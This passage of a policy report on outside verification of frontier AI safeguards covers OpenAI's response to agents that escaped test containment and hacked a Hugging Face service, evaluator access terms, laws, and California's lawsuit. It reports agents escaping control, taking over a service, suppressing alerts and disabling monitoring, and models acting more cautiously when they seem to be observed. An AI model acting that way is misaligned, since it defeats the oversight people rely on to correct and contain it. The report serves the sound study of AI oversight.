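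After the September run, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and other use of its most capable models with tools. It said that it would not resume training the model involved. Before the other paused work resumes, according to the conditions Kahn quotes, the company must validate that it has closed the gap and do further red teaming of the system. These conditions are better than a fixed date because staff can test whether they have been met. But the first pause had also ended after repairs and tests, and a gap remained. The company should also have to pass a shutdown drill, because the escape would have been short if the automatic stop had worked.

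### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI's September proposal to require safety documentation for frontier reinforcement learning runs could make such checks a condition of training. A safety case for containment would start with a claim, for example that no agent in the run can act on an outside system for more than five minutes. It would then explain how the isolation tests, credential checks and drills support that claim and which assumptions they depend on.

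The system keeps changing during a training run while the company relies on the safety case. The safety case should therefore state when it expires, perhaps after a set amount of training, a jump in hacking ability or any confirmed breach of the boundary.

If such a rule covered tests as well as training, it would have ended the case for OpenAI's evaluations on 5 July, when OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over the software service. Before OpenAI restarted on 7 July, someone would have had to argue in writing that the agents couldn't find another flaw in the service. OpenAI had fixed the flaws it knew about, and a reviewer under pressure might have accepted that as enough. A stricter reviewer could have asked for a second barrier that would still hold if the service failed again.

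## Outside verification and legal duties

When OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, its own staff judged whether its repairs were good enough, even though the company wanted the evaluation results. They may have judged well, but a developer that checks its own safeguards chooses the tests, sees the results first and decides which ones to publish, so a favourable verdict is weak evidence for outsiders. OpenAI itself cites protection against "self-confirmation" as a reason for using third-party assessors.

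### What an outsider can check

The access an outsider needs depends on the question.

| Question | Access needed | Weakness of the developer's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did staff follow the company's safety policy? | Internal policies, dated approvals, and the staff who gave them | The company can describe the policy and leave out the exceptions |
| Does the misuse filter stop attacks? | The complete service, with permission to attack it | Staff tend to test for disguises they already know |
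| What could the model do if its safeguards failed? | The unreleased model, with refusals and filters off | A low score lets the company release the model sooner |
| Has an agent left its environment? | Complete logs, and network records the agent can't alter | The company can hand over a favourable selection |
| Would an alert stop a dangerous run? | The staff on duty, and permission to hold an unannounced drill | Managers may warn staff that a drill is coming |
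| Has the company repaired a fault? | A second visit | Engineers may have fixed only the example in the report |

METR (2026) had some of this access when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI provided the finished model, a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails, and the model's raw reasoning. METR could test all three itself. OpenAI also updated its answers to a risk questionnaire, which METR would have needed other evidence, such as logs or interviews, to confirm.

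Auditing whether a company followed its procedure is different from testing whether the safeguard works. Suppose a company's policy requires 100 hours of red teaming on a filter before each release. An auditor can read the timesheets, interview the red teamers and confirm that they did the work. A tester might still get past the filter in two hours, because the red team was unskilled or the policy required too little. A filter can also hold up well even though staff skipped the red teaming. But a test only shows how the filter performs that day, so an audit is useful for judging whether the company would be likely to notice if its performance changed.

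Documents alone are a poor basis for outside verification or legal duties. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, because auditors mainly need access to people. The Hugging Face incident supports his argument. A log could show that a security tool raised an alert in June, but an auditor would have to ask the staff on call why they let the run continue.

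An outside evaluator's presence can also affect test results. Transluce found that frontier models behave slightly differently depending on whom they appear to be talking to, and tend to be more cautious with employees of AI labs. Chiodo therefore wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples don't reveal new problems before they happen. An evaluator with access to both test results and logs of ordinary use can compare them to check whether the model behaved differently in the tests.

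### The offshore comparison

UK offshore operators have had to arrange independent checks of their safety-critical elements since the 1990s. The verifier judges whether each element is suitable as well as whether it is in good condition, so a working fire pump would still fail the check if it were too small for the fires that might occur.

The operator chooses the verifier and normally pays for the work. To count as independent under the law, verifiers must not have had any responsibility for what they assess that might compromise their objectivity. They must also be separate enough from the managers in charge of it to remain objective. The operator must record any reservations the verifier has about the operator's list of elements, and a government regulator can inspect that record.

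AI developers have no agreed list of safety-critical elements, publish few measurable standards, and often have no regulator that would follow up on an evaluator's reservations. Evaluators usually have to negotiate with the company over what they will examine, so the company can keep its weakest safeguards out of the assessment.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that the agreement is not legally enforceable, and that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

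Under the one-page accord, each company agrees to monitor its models and prevent them from hacking other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems. An external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings.

The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Instead, the signatories will meet regularly to develop standards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also doesn't define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different assessments. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules. Still, legislators can define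 independence, as they have in offshore law.

### Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic had already promised more than the accord requires. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside an AI company with roughly the same access as an employee. Six days later the company named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator.

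Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes work led by Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, that covers red teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. Anthropic expects embedded evaluators to watch models during training, follow release decisions, speak directly to employees and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. If Accenture gets all this access, it could both audit procedures and test safeguards.

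Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Its arrangement with Accenture is not exclusive, and according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Anthropic planned to add other evaluators and Accenture planned to work with other developers. An evaluator with several clients can compare their safeguards and has less to lose if one client ends its contract.

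### Four evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November the company announced agreements with four organisations and linked them to its commitments under the accord. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes many of the terms.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Terms |
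|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and flagged behaviour; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures its monitors may have missed | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run; a broader test of the monitors awaits agreement |
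| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Apollo's work is the closest to checking a safety case. It will assess four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. Apollo can report any claim it couldn't assess.

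These assessments are useful but fall short of Altman's pledge. Thezvi notes that the evaluators cannot access Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging service, and that none of them is checking whether the company follows its own safety practices. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for choosing which employees Apollo can interview. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms the article describes come from the announcements.

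OpenAI says it designed the process to balance deep access with security and confidentiality. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that AI companies also worry that evaluators could take secrets to rivals. That is a good reason to supervise how evaluators handle code and model weights, but a weaker reason for the company to choose whom they interview, since evaluators bound to secrecy can keep interviews confidential too.

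### Who pays, and who else does business

Anthropic pays Accenture directly because it considers the work urgent, but it thinks long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on evaluator independence. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they wanted evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies and to accept no payment that depends on their findings.

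Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business. It has run a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture could therefore lose more than the evaluation contract if its report is unfavourable. This doesn't show that Accenture would soften its findings, but Anthropic could have avoided the doubt by starting with an evaluator that sells only evaluations.

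METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and it was discussing work at Anthropic that it would fund itself. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Few people understand frontier models well, and many of them have worked together, so a rule against all personal connections would leave hardly anyone to do the work. Disclosing the ties and having a second organisation check the findings would be more practical.

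Evaluators who work inside a company can also become too close to it. Chiodo expects that embedded auditors will make friends with the staff and find it harder to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the evaluators would reduce this risk, though each new team would need time to learn the company's systems.

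### What evaluators can publish

Developers' control over what an outside assessor publishes varies, even between assessments by the same assessor. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's June post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its work on Claude Opus 5.5, but METR approved the final text.

The terms were more restrictive in a pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, each sent one researcher to examine the company's monitoring system. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page report, but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive material, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had done so. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards,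 but the evaluators had not verified the patches.

Apollo's terms are better because OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not a finding that is just unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions limit its conclusions. However, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it in another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers would know that something was missing but not whether it was important.

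### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators depend on employees willing to talk to them. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies.

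OpenAI gave a different account in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said an investigation had found that the three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the breach of trust went beyond what their public letter covered, and denied firing them for raising safety concerns. Boston 25 News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company did not say exactly what they had done.

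Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. Either way, employees who don't know which disclosure led to the dismissals may decide it is safest to tell an evaluator very little. A company could reduce that fear by writing down what staff may share and naming someone who can approve doubtful cases in advance.

### Too few evaluators

Three outside researchers spent six days on site for the Hugging Face investigation. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three researchers, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

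Chiodo wants every role in a development team to have a counterpart in the audit team. By that standard, two visiting researchers can't audit a frontier company. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity, which could pay to train many more evaluators. But the field could also come to depend on money from a company it has to judge.

### What the laws require

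The laws differ most over whether a developer has to bring in anyone from outside.

| Law | Who must verify what | How often | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer assesses its own catastrophic risks and safeguards, and discloses how far it used outside evaluators | Yearly review of its safety framework; a report with each new model; summaries on internal use, normally every three months | The public sees the framework and model reports, with redactions; a state emergency office receives the internal-use summaries |
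| New York's RAISE Act | The developer assesses itself under its published framework | Yearly review, after the law takes effect in January 2027 | The public sees the framework; the state receives incident reports |
| Illinois's SB 315 | An independent third party audits the developer | Every year from 2028 | The law sets requirements for access to the audit results and for publishing them |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer evaluates its model; under the Code, qualified outsiders also evaluate it, with exceptions | Around release, and again when the risk assessment needs a full update | The EU's AI Office receives the Model Report; the public may get a summary |

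Illinois has the clearest audit duty, and it also requires developers to publish a framework on catastrophic risks and update it every year. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on the bills, describes the auditors' job in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* as verifying that companies follow the law and their safety protocols. An auditor could do this by inspecting records without ever trying to get past a filter, so how much the audits reveal will depend on whether they include such tests.

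California is setting rules for AI auditors but does not yet require developers to hire them. Under SB 813, passed in 2026, a state agency convenes working groups to write standards for independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bars anyone not listed from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia told a state commission to recommend a licensing system, which legislators may consider in early 2027.

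The EU's Code goes further than SB 53 on testing because it asks for outside evaluations that cover how well safeguards work. But a company can skip them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches early and finds no qualified evaluator. Qualified evaluators are in short supply, so the second exception could matter a lot. The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties are binding. The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

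### Putting SB 53 into practice

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. AI changes so fast that a detailed rule could soon be obsolete, but waiting for better evidence could expose people to serious harm. California therefore lets companies design their own safeguards and makes them disclose evidence, which government bodies can check. The evidence can then inform stricter laws.

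The Carnegie report warns that early implementation decisions will affect California's approach for years. Officials have to decide which companies the law covers, how detailed their frameworks must be, and which incident reports need attention first. For safeguards, the level of detail matters most. Nobody can show that a company broke a promise of only "appropriate monitoring", but a commitment to monitor every training run with tools would be easy to check against logs.

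The report also recommends that California strengthen its assessment ecosystem and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One of its writers worked for Transluce, another has since joined Anthropic, and an adviser has since joined OpenAI. These ties show again how small the pool of experts is, but they don't undermine the argument.

### California's suit against OpenAI

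On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its testing practices. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, both under general laws not written for AI. One alleges unfair competition, including misleading statements about safety, and the other alleges that OpenAI's unsafe development and testing are a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a considerable number of people.

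Bonta alleges that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are self-reported cases, not confirmed attacks. According to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the suit also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

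California wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 for each violation. It also seeks orders requiring the company to install monitoring systems and use secure test environments, as Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports. If the state wins these orders, someone will have to verify that OpenAI obeys them.

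OpenAI told CBS News that the California attorney general's lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). It said it had made an extensive and transparent effort since the incident to understand the behaviour, and would keep working with the attorney general. No court has ruled on the allegations.

### Should audits be compulsory?

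OpenAI's pledge is a good argument for making audits compulsory. In September, Altman offered evaluators access like an employee's, but the November agreements gave them less. An evaluator without a legal right of access can refuse poor terms, but the company can then look for another evaluator who will accept them. A law can set minimum terms for every developer, including those that never signed the accord.

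People who favour voluntary assessment can reply that nobody yet knows what a good audit of a frontier model involves. If a law required one too early, companies might pay for a cheap review of documents and present it as proof of safety. Even an established profession like financial auditing can fail, as when Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts before both companies collapsed. Pilots like those at OpenAI let evaluators learn which kinds of access are useful before legislators require them.

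Governments can also test models themselves. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that the testers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent and got an attack that worked about half the time. Government testers don't depend on a developer's fees, and they may know about threats they can't share with a private auditor. But this testing was voluntary too, and governments can be secretive. The US government published little of its reasoning when it suspended Fable 5.

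Lawmakers have reason to leave test methods out of a statute while there are no agreed tests, but they need not let companies choose the terms of access. A law could require developers to give auditors complete logs and private interviews, forbid payments that depend on the findings, and let a regulator update the tests as methods improve. It should also require a direct test of the most critical safeguards, since an auditor who only reads records may approve a filter that no longer works. Yearly audits would still not replace the developer's own, much more frequent tests.
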